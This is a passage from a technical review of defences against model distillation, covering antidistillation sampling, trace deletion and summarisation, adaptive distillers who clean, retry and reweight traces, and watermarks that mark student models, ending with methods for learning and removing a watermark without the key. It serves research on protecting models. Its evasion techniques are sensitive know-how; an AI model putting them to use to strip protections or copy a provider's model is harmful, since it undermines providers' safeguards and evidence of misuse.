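| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 31.1% |
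| Limit of 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Limit of 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Planted errors hurt customers more than they hurt the student. At the 30% rate, the accuracy of the mathematics answers served to customers fell from 78.4% to about 60%, while the student's accuracy fell by 1.2 points, leaving it more reliable than the service it had copied. Only the student's conversation score fell steadily as the error rate rose, and the judge for that test was the same model that Jiang used as the starting point for the student.

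Most of the other differences are too small to interpret. With 500 mathematics problems and 164 coding problems, chance can easily move a score by two points, which is probably why heavy paraphrasing appears to help. The table also has no row for the student before distillation, so it doesn't show how much of each score came from the teacher.

Jiang concludes that a rewrite that keeps a response correct and preserves its meaning also seems to preserve its value for training. PART is a counterexample, since its traces stayed very close to the originals in meaning and still hurt students. Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement. Jiang's teacher ran with its thinking mode off, so its responses probably had little self-talk to remove, and the paraphraser was told to reword the text, not to target what a student learns from. The teacher and student also came from the same model family,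 which may make copying easier. Generic rewording probably doesn't work, but Jiang's result is weak evidence about rewriting designed to do harm.

### Will the distiller notice?

A defence that works when the student trains on every output may fail if the distiller can identify and discard the altered text. The usual score for a defence compares the teacher's accuracy with the student's, so it doesn't measure this weakness. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for right answers reached through malformed reasoning. Some traces from antidistillation sampling have this flaw, which a distiller can easily spot.

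Subtler changes can leave evidence too. PART cuts self-talk words from 2.9% of a trace to 0.4%. According to Ding and colleagues, simply counting these words identifies 88.3% of rewritten traces while wrongly flagging 1% of normal ones. They present this as a benefit because it could help a provider recognise copied material. But a distiller with some older, unaltered traces could use the same count to detect the rewriting.

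*Protecting the Trace* (Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2026) includes a limit on detectability in its definition of the problem. The provider looks for the altered data that does the most harm to whichever student would cope with it best, while keeping the data within a set distance of the original. In the paper's mathematical analysis, this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the altered and normal output distributions. If the provider adds random noise of total variance σ² to the logits at each of k independent positions, the expected divergence is at most kσ²/2, so altering fewer positions lowers this upper bound.

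The version of *Protecting the Trace* listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, applies this in a method called TraceGuard. It deletes up to a fixed number of sentences that begin with words such as "Wait", "Hold on" or "Alternatively". Earlier research had found that such sentences, in which a model plans or questions its own reasoning, have an outsized influence on the final answer. TraceGuard doesn't require a proxy student or retraining, and it doesn't change the final answer.

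The current version measures attention, instead of using a word list, to choose what to delete. Attention heads are the components of a language model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The software finds the heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, then deletes the sentences that receive most of these heads' attention from later text. The paper calls these sentences thought anchors. The method still needs no proxy student, but the provider has to run the teacher over each trace again to score the sentences.

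A new theorem shows that if each token depends only on the m tokens before it, and every possible token has a probability of at least γ, then deleting k separate stretches at fixed positions changes the distribution by at most k · m · log(1/γ). The bound doesn't depend on the length of each stretch, so it is the same for deleting a sentence as for deleting a word. It is weak in practice because a language model can draw on everything it has written so far, and once m is as long as the trace, the bound is no lower than for replacing every token. Choosing which sentences to delete by looking at the text adds another term to the bound.

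Hartman and colleagues compared altered traces with the originals by vocabulary, meaning and length, and had a language model grade the quality of both from 1 to 5. They also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a separate model predicts the text. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, unaltered traces got an average grade of 4.42. Traces with ten deletions got 3.67, and traces from even the mildest setting of antidistillation sampling got 1.89.

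Perplexity gave the opposite ranking. Ten deletions roughly doubled it, while antidistillation sampling lowered it below normal because the sampled traces contain a lot of repetition, which is very easy to predict. In a separate comparison on competition mathematics, repeated tokens made up 41% of the text. A distiller who looked for both unusually low and unusually high perplexity would have a chance of catching both methods. The comparisons of vocabulary and meaning are less relevant to detection because they require the original trace, which a distiller doesn't have.

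Deletion is clearly better for customers than antidistillation sampling. On the same mathematics problems, deletion removed about ten sentences and 22% of the tokens per trace, and the accuracy of the answers stayed at 56%. Antidistillation sampling lowered it to 36%. But antidistillation sampling also did more harm to the student, a small Gemma model, which scored 7.9% after training on those traces and 11.9% after training on traces with deletions.

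Sampling lost much of its advantage over deletion when the distiller asked for each answer four times and kept the longest correct response. The student trained on sampled traces rose to 11.0% accuracy, while the student trained on traces with deletions stayed at 11.9%. Deletion was therefore harder to get around but still slightly weaker overall. On MMLU-Pro, deletion didn't lower the students' accuracy at all.

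### Withholding the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning trace, or replacing it with a summary, also makes outputs worse for training. It gives distillers less to learn from without adding anything meant to mislead. Honest customers still get a correct answer and, if the summary is accurate, a true account of how the model reached it. A provider can therefore treat everyone the same way without first identifying the distillers.

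Summaries give customers less detail. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, about 18% of the original steps had a close match in the summaries, compared with 91% in PART's traces, and readers clearly preferred PART's traces for the information they gave.

Removing the reasoning was the only defence in Jiang's table with a large effect. It cut the student's mathematics score by more than half. Jiang says this left the student worse than before distillation, because training on bare answers taught it to skip the working. So a provider can harm a student just by withholding text, at least if the distiller trains on whatever arrives. Coding scores were unaffected, perhaps because a program contains most of its own reasoning.

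The size of the mathematics result is doubtful, though. The teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which shouldn't happen if the software removes the working only after the teacher has finished and keeps the answer. The removal step probably lost or damaged many answers. If so, the test exaggerates what customers lose when a provider hides the reasoning properly, and it may exaggerate the harm to the student too.

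A summary also contains information about the original reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes trace inversion, in which a separate model learns to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summary and the final answer. The distiller then trains the student on the reconstruction, which needn't match what the teacher wrote as long as it is good enough to learn from.

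## Do degraded outputs stop a distiller who adapts?

Most results so far come from experiments with a passive distiller, who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. A company building a serious model would probably clean the data, retry bad answers and then train further. Three studies from 2026 tested defences, mainly antidistillation sampling (ADS), against distillers who do some of these things. ADS lost most of its effect in most of the tests, but in one experiment it kept working after further training.

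### Queries, prompts and interface

Libon and colleagues argue that it means little to call a defence effective without specifying the distiller it has to stop. They describe a distiller by two numbers and a list of features:

- The query budget, Q, is the total number of requests the distiller can send to the teacher.
- The data budget, D, is the number of distinct prompts the distiller has.
- The interface profile, P, covers what the provider's service allows. It includes the inputs a customer controls, such as the temperature or the opening words of the model's reply (a feature called prefill). It also includes any processing before the reply goes out, such as summarising the reasoning, and any extra output, such as token probabilities.

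Computation on the distiller's own machines counts as free, because the provider has no way to limit it.

Earlier experiments sent each prompt once, so Q and D were equal. In practice, good prompts take work to write, but repeating one costs only the price of a request. A distiller with more queries than prompts can retry the failures, but if it has fewer, it has to choose which prompts to send.

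### Cleaning and retrying

For their case study, Libon and colleagues repeated the original ADS experiment with the same three models and 5,231 GSM8K prompts. They focused on settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems.

The simplest countermeasure was to delete repeated passages. A short script can collapse the repeated characters, lines and phrases in ADS traces without any knowledge of the defence. This recovered much of the accuracy the student had lost to ADS, and it took no extra queries. At the stronger settings in this range, training on the raw traces had made the student worse than it was without distillation. After the deletions, distillation improved the student at every setting in the range.

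Other ways of cleaning the traces had mixed results. When the researchers also had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, pick out noisy tokens to delete, the student's losses roughly matched the teacher's. Discarding traces with wrong answers helped only slightly. Removing tokens that the student model found improbable made things worse, perhaps because some of those tokens were worth learning.

Retries added little when the distiller had only 5,231 queries, because each one took a query away from a new prompt. They helped much more with a larger budget. At the three weakest settings, doubling the budget to about 10,500 queries recovered almost all the lost accuracy. That loss is measured against a student trained on text from an equally accurate teacher that used a higher temperature instead of ADS. Raising the temperature does a student very little harm in this range.

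Using prefill to start every reply with the same ordinary word also raised the student's accuracy by about five points, whatever the query budget. Fixing the first word made what the teacher wrote next more predictable, so ADS had fewer tokens to change. With prefill and the larger query budgets, the student recovered almost fully at every setting in the 70% range. A provider can prevent this by removing prefill, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

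At the strongest setting tested, extra queries barely helped the distiller, because retries rarely produced a clean trace. But at that setting, the teacher's answers were too poor for a provider to sell.

#### How many retries should a test allow?

A defender could object that a doubled query budget is an arbitrary gift to the distiller. Libon and colleagues answer with what they call the matched-utility budget. If ADS makes more of the teacher's answers wrong, honest customers also have to ask again, and a distiller can reasonably retry as often as they do. This gives

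Q = D × (average number of tries an honest user needs to get a correct answer)

Suppose the teacher has a 95% chance of solving each prompt in the easier half and a 45% chance of solving each prompt in the harder half, for an average accuracy of 70%. An easy prompt takes 1.05 tries on average and a hard one 2.22, so the overall average is 1.64. For 5,231 prompts, the distiller would need about 8,600 queries.

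A provider can't avoid this problem by strengthening the defence, because more wrong answers mean more retries for everyone. In the experiments, the matched-utility budget gave near-complete recovery at the stronger settings in the 70% range. The estimate was conservative because it excluded prompts that the teacher hadn't solved after 16 tries.

The argument depends on customers and distillers being able to recognise a wrong answer. GSM8K comes with an answer key and a program can come with tests, but a customer or distiller who asks for a legal analysis may not notice a mistake. The argument also assumes that honest users receive the degraded text. If the provider alters only the outputs of suspected accounts, honest users have no reason to retry more than usual, and the formula no longer justifies a larger budget. The distiller can still retry, but an unusual number of repeated prompts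 might help the provider identify the account.

### Giving useful traces more weight

In *The Distillation Game*, Youssef Allouah and three colleagues treat the contest as a game between a provider and a distiller. The provider starts with the teacher's normal distribution of outputs, T, and releases an altered distribution, R. The distiller can't invent new outputs, but can give some of the released ones more weight in training, which produces an effective distribution, E. Each output y to a prompt x has a value v(x, y), which measures how much it helps the student. The provider wants the average value to be low and the distiller wants it to be high:

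min over R, max over E, of the average of v(x, y) when y is drawn from E

Both sides have limits. The provider must keep R within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of T, so that customers still get good answers. The distiller must keep E within a divergence ρ of R, and a passive distiller is the case ρ = 0. The best reply to a fixed opponent has the same form on each side:

E(y | x) ∝ R(y | x) · exp(η v(x, y))

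R(y | x) ∝ T(y | x) · exp(−λ v(x, y))

The constants η and λ depend on how far each side may go. The distiller can measure a trace's value with the same inner product as ADS but with the sign reversed, so that a trace is valuable if learning it would lower the student's loss on held-out problems. The second formula is then the rule that ADS approximates token by token.

The first formula gives the distiller a training method. For each small batch of traces, the software calculates a value for how well each trace points the student towards solving the held-out problems, then gives traces with higher values more weight. If three traces have values of 2, 0 and −2 and η is 0.5, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. A trace full of repeated nonsense stays in the data but has little influence. The distiller also has an advantage over the provider in calculating these values, because it can use the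 actual student and update them during training, whereas the provider has to rely on a proxy.

#### What reweighting recovered

Allouah and colleagues used the same teacher, proxy and student models as the original ADS experiments. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column compares trace generation time with that of an undefended teacher. The paper proposes the "product of experts" defence.

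| Test | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Reweighting student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1× |
| MATH | ADS | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5 points and the passive student's by 23. Reweighting cut the student's loss to 5 points, the same as the teacher's. It required no extra queries and could be combined with retries or rewriting, so an adaptive distiller could probably recover more accuracy than these results show.

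Simple filtering was much less effective. When the researchers discarded every trace that contained an unexpected script or a long run of one token, the passive student gained only 2.6 points against ADS. Libon and colleagues did much better by deleting only the repeated passages, probably because a trace that ends in a loop often begins with sound reasoning.

#### A cheaper defence

The product of experts comes from using a simpler measure of value, which is how much more likely the teacher is than the proxy to write the text. The provider then needs no gradient, only each model's probability for the next token v:

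p(v) ∝ p_teacher(v)^(1−γ) · p_proxy(v)^γ

If the teacher gives two candidate tokens 80% and 20%, and the proxy gives them 40% and 60%, the blended probabilities at γ = 0.65, the GSM8K setting in the table, are 56% and 44%. The text moves towards what the weaker proxy would have written, and at γ = 1 the customer would be reading the proxy's output.

The product of experts produces less gibberish than ADS because a token appears often only if both models give it a reasonable probability. A Claude model graded how easily a reader could check each step, and it gave these traces higher grades than those from ADS. Its grades agreed fairly well with a human's on a sample of 30. The two defences gave about the same protection against a reweighting student. The product of experts is therefore the better tradeoff, but on GSM8K it still lowered the teacher's score by 6 points while lowering the student's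 by only 7.

The paper also casts doubt on one of the largest effects reported for any defence. Trace rewriting by Ma and colleagues cut a student's GSM8K accuracy from 57.7% to 8.6%. But in the training data they published for that result, rewriting had shortened the median trace from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the rewritten traces had five words or fewer. Most of the drop in accuracy may therefore have come from removing the reasoning, which a provider can do without optimised rewriting.

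### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Developers of reasoning models usually follow fine-tuning on traces with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues therefore argue that a test run right after distillation measures a model before its training is complete. In their experiments, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 20% on three mathematics tests after distillation alone, 24% after reinforcement learning alone and 31% after both.

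Distillation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Distillation makes the student try a wider range of approaches, so it can solve more problems if it gets many attempts. Reinforcement learning then makes the successful approaches more common. This suggests that imperfect traces are enough for a distiller if they sometimes lead the student to a workable approach. Later training may also remove odd habits that get in the way of correct answers.

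To test this, the researchers trained a Qwen model with half a billion weights on ADS traces at three strengths, then applied reinforcement learning (RL). They repeated the two weaker settings with Llama-3.2-3B, a larger teacher and harder problems. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on the same three tests, before and after RL.

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
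|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| ADS, teacher's accuracy cut by 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| ADS, cut by 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| ADS, cut by 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

With Qwen, the differences between unaltered traces and traces from the two weaker ADS settings disappeared after reinforcement learning. The harm lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher was nearly useless.

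That is weaker evidence against ADS than it first appears, because even unaltered traces gave the Qwen student almost no lasting benefit. The student trained on them reached 40.6%, and the one that skipped distillation reached 40.3%, so ADS had little benefit to remove. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can repair a mildly damaged student, but not whether the damaged traces were still worth copying.

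The Llama experiment is more informative because distillation helped there, adding 3.6 points over reinforcement learning alone. ADS removed that benefit: even at the weaker setting and after reinforcement learning, the student finished 2 points below one that had never copied the teacher. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the altered traces may simply have come from a worse teacher, but that wouldn't matter to a provider if only the distiller received the worse text. A distiller who compared the two students could abandon the traces and avoid the harm, but would still lose the benefit of copying.

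In the same study, students trained with the help of providers' published reasoning summaries did about as well on harder mathematics, after reinforcement learning, as students trained on full traces. In OpenAI's November experiment, exact traces had given students an advantage in coding and defensive security, so the value of hiding the full trace may depend on the task and on how much training follows.

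### What defenders can still gain

A defence that a determined distiller can defeat may still be worth using if it burdens the provider little and the distiller more. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) makes this case for a method that changes the teacher's style. As the teacher writes, the software adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal state. Each of the four vectors produces a different style: a digression on an unrelated subject, a wrong approach that the teacher then abandons, dense jargon, or informal working notes. A secret key selects the style for each request, so the distiller can't learn to recognise a single pattern.

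Preparing the vectors took under five minutes, and they hardly slowed the teacher. Producing traces for 7,473 GSM8K problems took about two hours, compared with almost 25 for ADS, partly because ADS couldn't use the same fast software. Three of the four students lost roughly 9% to 11% of their accuracy on GSM8K. The strongest, Qwen3-8B, lost 6% to 7%.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay also tried to defeat their own method. Light paraphrasing didn't restore the students' accuracy, but rewriting by a general model with 14 billion weights did. A generic instruction to tidy the reasoning was enough, without any description of the styles. To get around the defence, a distiller therefore has to run a capable model over all the text it collects. That is a real expense for millions of exchanges, but probably a small one compared with the reinforcement learning that a serious developer would do anyway.

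They argue that secrecy raises the distiller's costs, because a distiller who receives plausible answers may keep paying for data and discover the problem only after training. This would work best against a careless distiller, since a careful one could train a small student on an early sample and check it. The defence also has to alter most of the data. Students performed clearly worse only when at least 75% of their traces were altered, and at 50% or less they did about as well as with unaltered text. A distiller with a good supply of clean transcripts might therefore not need to remove the altered ones.

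#### Combining defences

A provider can apply several defences to the same response. Allouah and colleagues note that it could generate a trace with the product of experts and then rewrite it, and ADS could run behind a service that also summarises the reasoning. Each layer might block a different countermeasure. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* aims for altered reasoning that stays fluent, which would make the altered parts harder for a distiller to spot and delete. But the losses in quality could add up, and none of the three studies tested a combination against an adaptive distiller.

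#### Looking at many requests together

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any general defence applied to one response at a time can succeed. A researcher who asks for a proof needs all its steps, and those steps are also what a student model needs to learn. If the provider removes them, the researcher loses them as well as the student model. If it disguises them instead, a distiller can probably rewrite the text to undo the disguise.

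They see more promise in what they call batch-level defences, which examine many related requests together. A provider can learn little about a sender from one request for a proof, but might learn a lot from 50,000 requests that cover every branch of mathematics. Such requests are hard to link because distillers spread them over many accounts and locations. Judging by published reports, providers can link them mainly in hindsight, and doing so in real time is still a research goal.

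A provider can also restrict a whole subject. Anthropic prevents Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity queries, and reported that this foiled a rival's attempt to improve its own cyber abilities using the model. Honest security researchers lose those answers too, so providers will probably accept this only where misuse would be especially dangerous.

### What small models and school mathematics leave untested

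The students in these experiments had between half a billion and 8 billion weights, and those given reinforcement learning after distillation had at most 3 billion. A commercial distiller may train a model a hundred times larger, and results so far conflict on whether degraded outputs harm stronger students more or less. The Qwen and Llama results differed, so a finding for one small model may not hold for another, let alone for a very large one.

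Libon and colleagues also used only 5,231 prompts, while the largest campaigns that Anthropic describes ran to many millions of exchanges. A distiller with that many exchanges could discard nine tenths of them and keep only the cleanest. Libon and colleagues didn't test a distiller who has more prompts than it can send and must choose among them.

Distillers can adapt more easily in school mathematics because its answers are easy to check. Retrying requires knowing which answers were wrong, the reweighting method uses held-out problems with good solutions, and reinforcement learning requires a way to score attempts. Programming often meets these conditions, but advice, writing and legal analysis often don't. Even so, the defences may not work any better in those areas. In *JudgeStealer* (2026), retraining the teacher's last layer to resist distillation had little effect on students that were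 copying its ability to judge other models' answers.

The experiments also provide little evidence about agents, which carry out long tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. In the GSM8K traces, an odd word in the middle usually didn't affect the final number. In a task with hundreds of commands, one misplaced token could make a command fail, so a setting that lowers arithmetic accuracy by a few points might make a customer's whole task fail.

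## Can outputs carry a mark that proves a model was copied?

A provider can mark a student model by giving its own outputs a faint statistical bias. The student picks up some of that bias in training, and the provider later tests for it. The text can stay good enough to sell, so the provider can mark everyone's outputs instead of guessing which accounts belong to distillers. A positive test can be very strong evidence that a model was trained on marked text, but it is much weaker evidence about how the developer got the text.

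### Green and red tokens

The best-known watermark for language models is the red-and-green-list scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The provider keeps a secret key, and its software does the following for each new token:

1. It puts the key and the last few tokens through a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
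2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. It draws the next token as usual.

The split changes with the preceding tokens, so a word that is green after "of the" may be red after "in the". If δ is 2 and the green tokens together have half the probability at some position, the boost raises their share to 88%. If one red token has 99% of the probability, the boost raises the green share only from 1% to 7%. The mark therefore builds up faster in free prose than in text where only one next token makes sense, such as much of arithmetic.

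Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If the text has T tokens, G of them green, and the green list is a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the usual score is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 4.2. About one in 90,000 unmarked texts of that length would score that high.

Commercial providers favour schemes that alter the text less. SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, draws several candidates from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, in which the key decides which candidates have the advantage in each round. Claude's outputs carry a version of it, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). Another scheme, Gumbel-max, uses the key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a random-looking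 number R between 0 and 1, then picks the candidate with the highest R^(1/p), where p is its probability under the model. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and get R values of 0.5 and 0.9, their scores are 0.42 and 0.59, so the scheme picks the less likely one.

Gumbel-max chooses each token exactly as often as the unmarked model would, averaged over all possible keys. But a provider uses only one key or a few. With a fixed key, Gumbel-max favors the same next tokens every time a given run of tokens appears, and a student model can learn this bias.

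### Why the student inherits a weaker mark

A student learns many small tendencies, one for each window (the run of preceding tokens that goes into the hash), without having the key or calculating any hashes. If green tokens follow "of the" unusually often in the transcripts, training makes the student more likely to produce those tokens after "of the" too. The inherited mark is weaker than the original because the student can learn a tendency only for windows it has seen, and it learns better from windows it has seen many times.

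Window length therefore matters a great deal. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 100,000 possible one-token windows but 10 billion two-token windows. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-7B on 200,000 marked question-and-answer pairs from GLM-4-9B, then tested a million tokens of the student's text for the mark. The table gives the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this extreme from a student that had learned nothing of the mark.

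| Preceding tokens in the hash | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one fixed list) | about 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁸ | about 10⁻⁴⁰²⁷ |
| 1 | about 10⁻²⁵³⁶ | about 10⁻⁸⁸⁶ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

With a window of three preceding tokens, neither mark was detectable in the student's text. But short windows make some schemes' text more repetitive and make the rules easier for a distiller to work out, so a provider can't simply choose the shortest one.

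### How much marked text a test needs

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) first showed that training on watermarked text can be detected reliably from the traces the watermark leaves in the model. They called this effect radioactivity, a word earlier researchers had used for altered images that leave a trace in any classifier trained on them.

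The teacher, Llama-2-chat-7B, wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, totaling about 14 million tokens. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-1-7B students on mixtures in which between 0% and 100% of the text carried a green-list mark. They tested each student under four conditions, which varied whether the provider had the student's weights and whether it knew which transcripts the student might have trained on. The table shows the marked share at which each test gave strong evidence.

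| Text available to the provider | Student's weights available | Only the student's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's own transcripts | 1% (p below 10⁻³⁰) | 1% (p below 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Other marked text of a similar kind | 5% (p below 10⁻⁵) | 10% (p below 10⁻⁵) |

The second row is more realistic when distillers spread their requests over thousands of accounts. Having the student's weights helps because the provider can run marked text through the student and read its prediction at every position, which recreates the contexts where a habit should appear. A provider can do this with any model whose developer publishes the weights. Without the weights, it has to query the student, about 10,000 times in this experiment, and score only the tokens that follow windows found in the marked text.

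The experiment also showed that test prompts can cause false alarms. The prompts contain marked text, and a model that repeats a phrase from its prompt produces green tokens even if it never trained on marked text. In the outputs-only test, students with no marked training data got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰, which would look like overwhelming proof of copying. Sander and colleagues fixed this by scoring each combination of window and token only once and skipping windows that were already in the prompt. The average then rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

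The provider also has to test the student on the kind of text it was trained on. For a student trained on marked English, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ on English text, but between roughly 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages. Combining the results of several tests helps a provider that doesn't know what the distiller collected.

#### Marks in reasoning traces

In *TextSeal* (May 2026), Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta repeated the test on reasoning traces with three watermarks that aim to preserve the teacher's probabilities. They compared Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text and their own TextSeal, which switches at random between two Gumbel-max keys so that the same prompt can get different answers. The teacher, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion weights, wrote traces for 5,000 mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on about 2,000 to 2,400 correct traces per scheme.

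All three marks transferred to the student. With more weight on positions where the teacher had a real choice of words, the p-value for TextSeal was about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The marked traces were still good training material. Training on them raised the student's GSM8K score from 64.5% to between 75% and 80%, compared with 75.5% for unmarked traces.

Every scheme in this experiment used three preceding tokens, the length at which Pan and colleagues detected no mark. The results probably differ because the tests were different. The Meta researchers had the student's weights and fed it the traces it had trained on, where a mark should be. Pan and colleagues prompted their student with unrelated web text and read only its output. The Meta result is therefore the easiest case for a provider, which would need the suspect model's weights and would need to have kept the right transcripts.

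TextSeal has little effect on the speed or quality of the answers honest customers get. It added at most 0.3% to generation time. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, human judges preferred the marked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and rated the rest as ties. Scores on two coding tests fell by one to four points, mostly because of small omissions such as a missing import line. Antidistillation sampling aims to do more than TextSeal, but it reduces quality much further and needs far more computation.

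### From green tokens to a p-value

The calculation behind such a test can be quite simple. Xu and colleagues use a version in which the provider takes n pieces of text, each ending in a different window, and finds the average probability that the student continues with a green token. Without the weights, it samples one next token after each piece and counts the green ones. If the observed green fraction is g and chance would give γ, then

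p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With half the tokens green by chance and 10,000 contexts, the results are:

| Green fraction, g | p-value |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 0.52 | 0.0003 |
| 0.53 | 0.00000002 |

A bias far too small for a reader to notice can therefore be strong evidence. Because the excess over chance is squared, halving the bias quadruples the number of contexts needed. For example, a g of 0.51 would give the same 0.0003 with 40,000 contexts.

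The formula is an upper bound, based on a general inequality about averages, so any error is in the suspect's favour. For sampled tokens, a standard calculation at g = 0.52 gives about 0.00003, ten times lower than the bound. The bound assumes that the provider chose its key at random and independently of the student. A provider that tried thousands of keys would eventually get a low p-value from an innocent model. Testing many models can also produce false alarms, since a threshold of 0.01 allows up to one, on average, in every hundred innocent models.

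### Antidistillation fingerprinting

An ordinary green list boosts every green token equally, without regard to what a student will learn from it. Xu and colleagues' antidistillation fingerprinting instead favours tokens that should make a student more likely to write green tokens later. It keeps the inner-product formula of antidistillation sampling but replaces the held-out loss with the proxy's total probability of choosing a green token at the current position:

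L = Σ q_t, summed over the green tokens t

where q_t is the proxy's probability for token t.

Because the green list changes at every position, a single precomputed gradient no longer suffices, so the researchers work with logits instead of weights. If the logit of token i rises slightly, q_t changes at the rate q_t(1[i = t] − q_i), where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Adding this up over the green tokens gives the effect of logit i on L:

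r_i = q_i(1[i is green] − L)

Training changes weights, though, and one change in the weights moves many logits together. Let J be the table of rates at which each logit changes with each weight, and let K = JJᵀ, which records how strongly the logits move together. The antidistillation score of token t is then exactly

Δ_t = (e_t − q)ᵀ K r

where e_t is a list with a 1 for token t and 0 for every other token. K is far too expensive to compute for every word. Xu and colleagues replace it with a constant multiple of the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that the logits move independently and equally easily. This is exactly true if training changes only the proxy's last layer, and otherwise it is an approximation.

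With that replacement, Δ_t is proportional to r_t minus a term that is the same for every token. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so that term drops out, leaving

Δ_t = q_t(1[t is green] − L)

Suppose the proxy gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and third are green. L is 0.7, and the scores are 0.18, −0.21 and 0.03. An ordinary green list would boost the first and third equally, but the fingerprint boosts the first six times as much. Unlikely green tokens get almost no boost, so the text should contain fewer odd words.

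#### What the fingerprint achieved

At the same teacher accuracy in the main GSM8K experiment, the fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01 and an ordinary green list gave 0.09. The fingerprint also gave a better trade-off between detection and quality in dialogue and coding, including when the student was a Llama model and the proxy was a Qwen model.

A p-value of 0.01 would be a poor basis for accusing a company, but collecting more contexts could strengthen the evidence. By the formula above, four times as many contexts with the same green fraction would lower 0.01 to 10⁻⁸ and 0.09 to about 0.00007. The comparison favors the provider in one respect, because the researchers built the mathematics test from new answers to the same prompts that the student had trained on. In practice, a provider would have to guess those prompts.

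Xu and colleagues also mixed marked with unmarked answers, since a provider may alter only the replies it sends to suspected accounts. As the marked share fell, both methods gave weaker evidence. The fingerprint worked better than the other method until the share was so small that neither worked well.

That test used very strong marks. The fingerprint had cut the teacher's accuracy to 52%, and the green list had cut it to 47%. No provider could sell such inaccurate answers for long, so the test gives little information about mild marks in partly marked data. The 2024 radioactivity experiment is more encouraging because the mark was detectable in the student when 5% of the training text was marked, but that student trained on far more text than the traces for 7,473 problems used here.

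### Marking scores instead of text

These methods work only if the distiller trains on text the teacher wrote. A student can instead write all of its training text itself and learn from the teacher's grades, as a DeepSeek model allegedly did with grades from Claude. For this case, *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the grades.

The provider picks features on which good answers can differ, such as top-down or bottom-up programming, and secretly registers a preferred option for each. The grader adds 5 points out of 100 to an answer that uses the preferred option and meets a minimum standard, and subtracts 5 for the opposite option. Answers that differ by more than 10 points in quality stay in the same order, so the grades remain useful. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, the student drifts towards the registered options.

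With one feature at a time, the students' use of the preferred option rose by 6 to 65 percentage points, and their accuracy barely changed. In a later test with a 1% false-alarm threshold, the method identified all eight marked students and flagged none of the 40 unmarked models from other families.

The p-value here comes from ranking the suspect model against a pool of unmarked models. With M models in the pool, it can't fall below 1/(M + 1), so even a perfect result against 200 models gives only about 0.005. Token watermarks can reach much smaller p-values because their randomness comes from a key that the provider controls.

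### Removing a mark

A distiller can try to remove the watermark from the transcripts before training or from the student afterwards. Pan and colleagues tried both. The crucial step was learning the watermark's rules without the key. To do this, they compared the student's predictions before and after training, averaging over many contexts that ended in the same token. Averaging mostly cancelled out what the student had learned about the subject matter, which varied between contexts, and left the watermark's bias, which was the same in each.

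The distiller can then paraphrase the transcripts with a model that avoids the suspected green tokens, or leave them unchanged and subtract the learned bias from the student's logits as the student generates text. The table shows the results for a green list that depends on one preceding token. The p-values are for 30,000 tokens, and the hours are averages over several watermarks on a machine with eight high-end chips. MT-Bench tests general conversation.

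| Student | p-value | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not distilled | – | 2.64 | – |
| Distilled, mark left in | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 3.99 | – |
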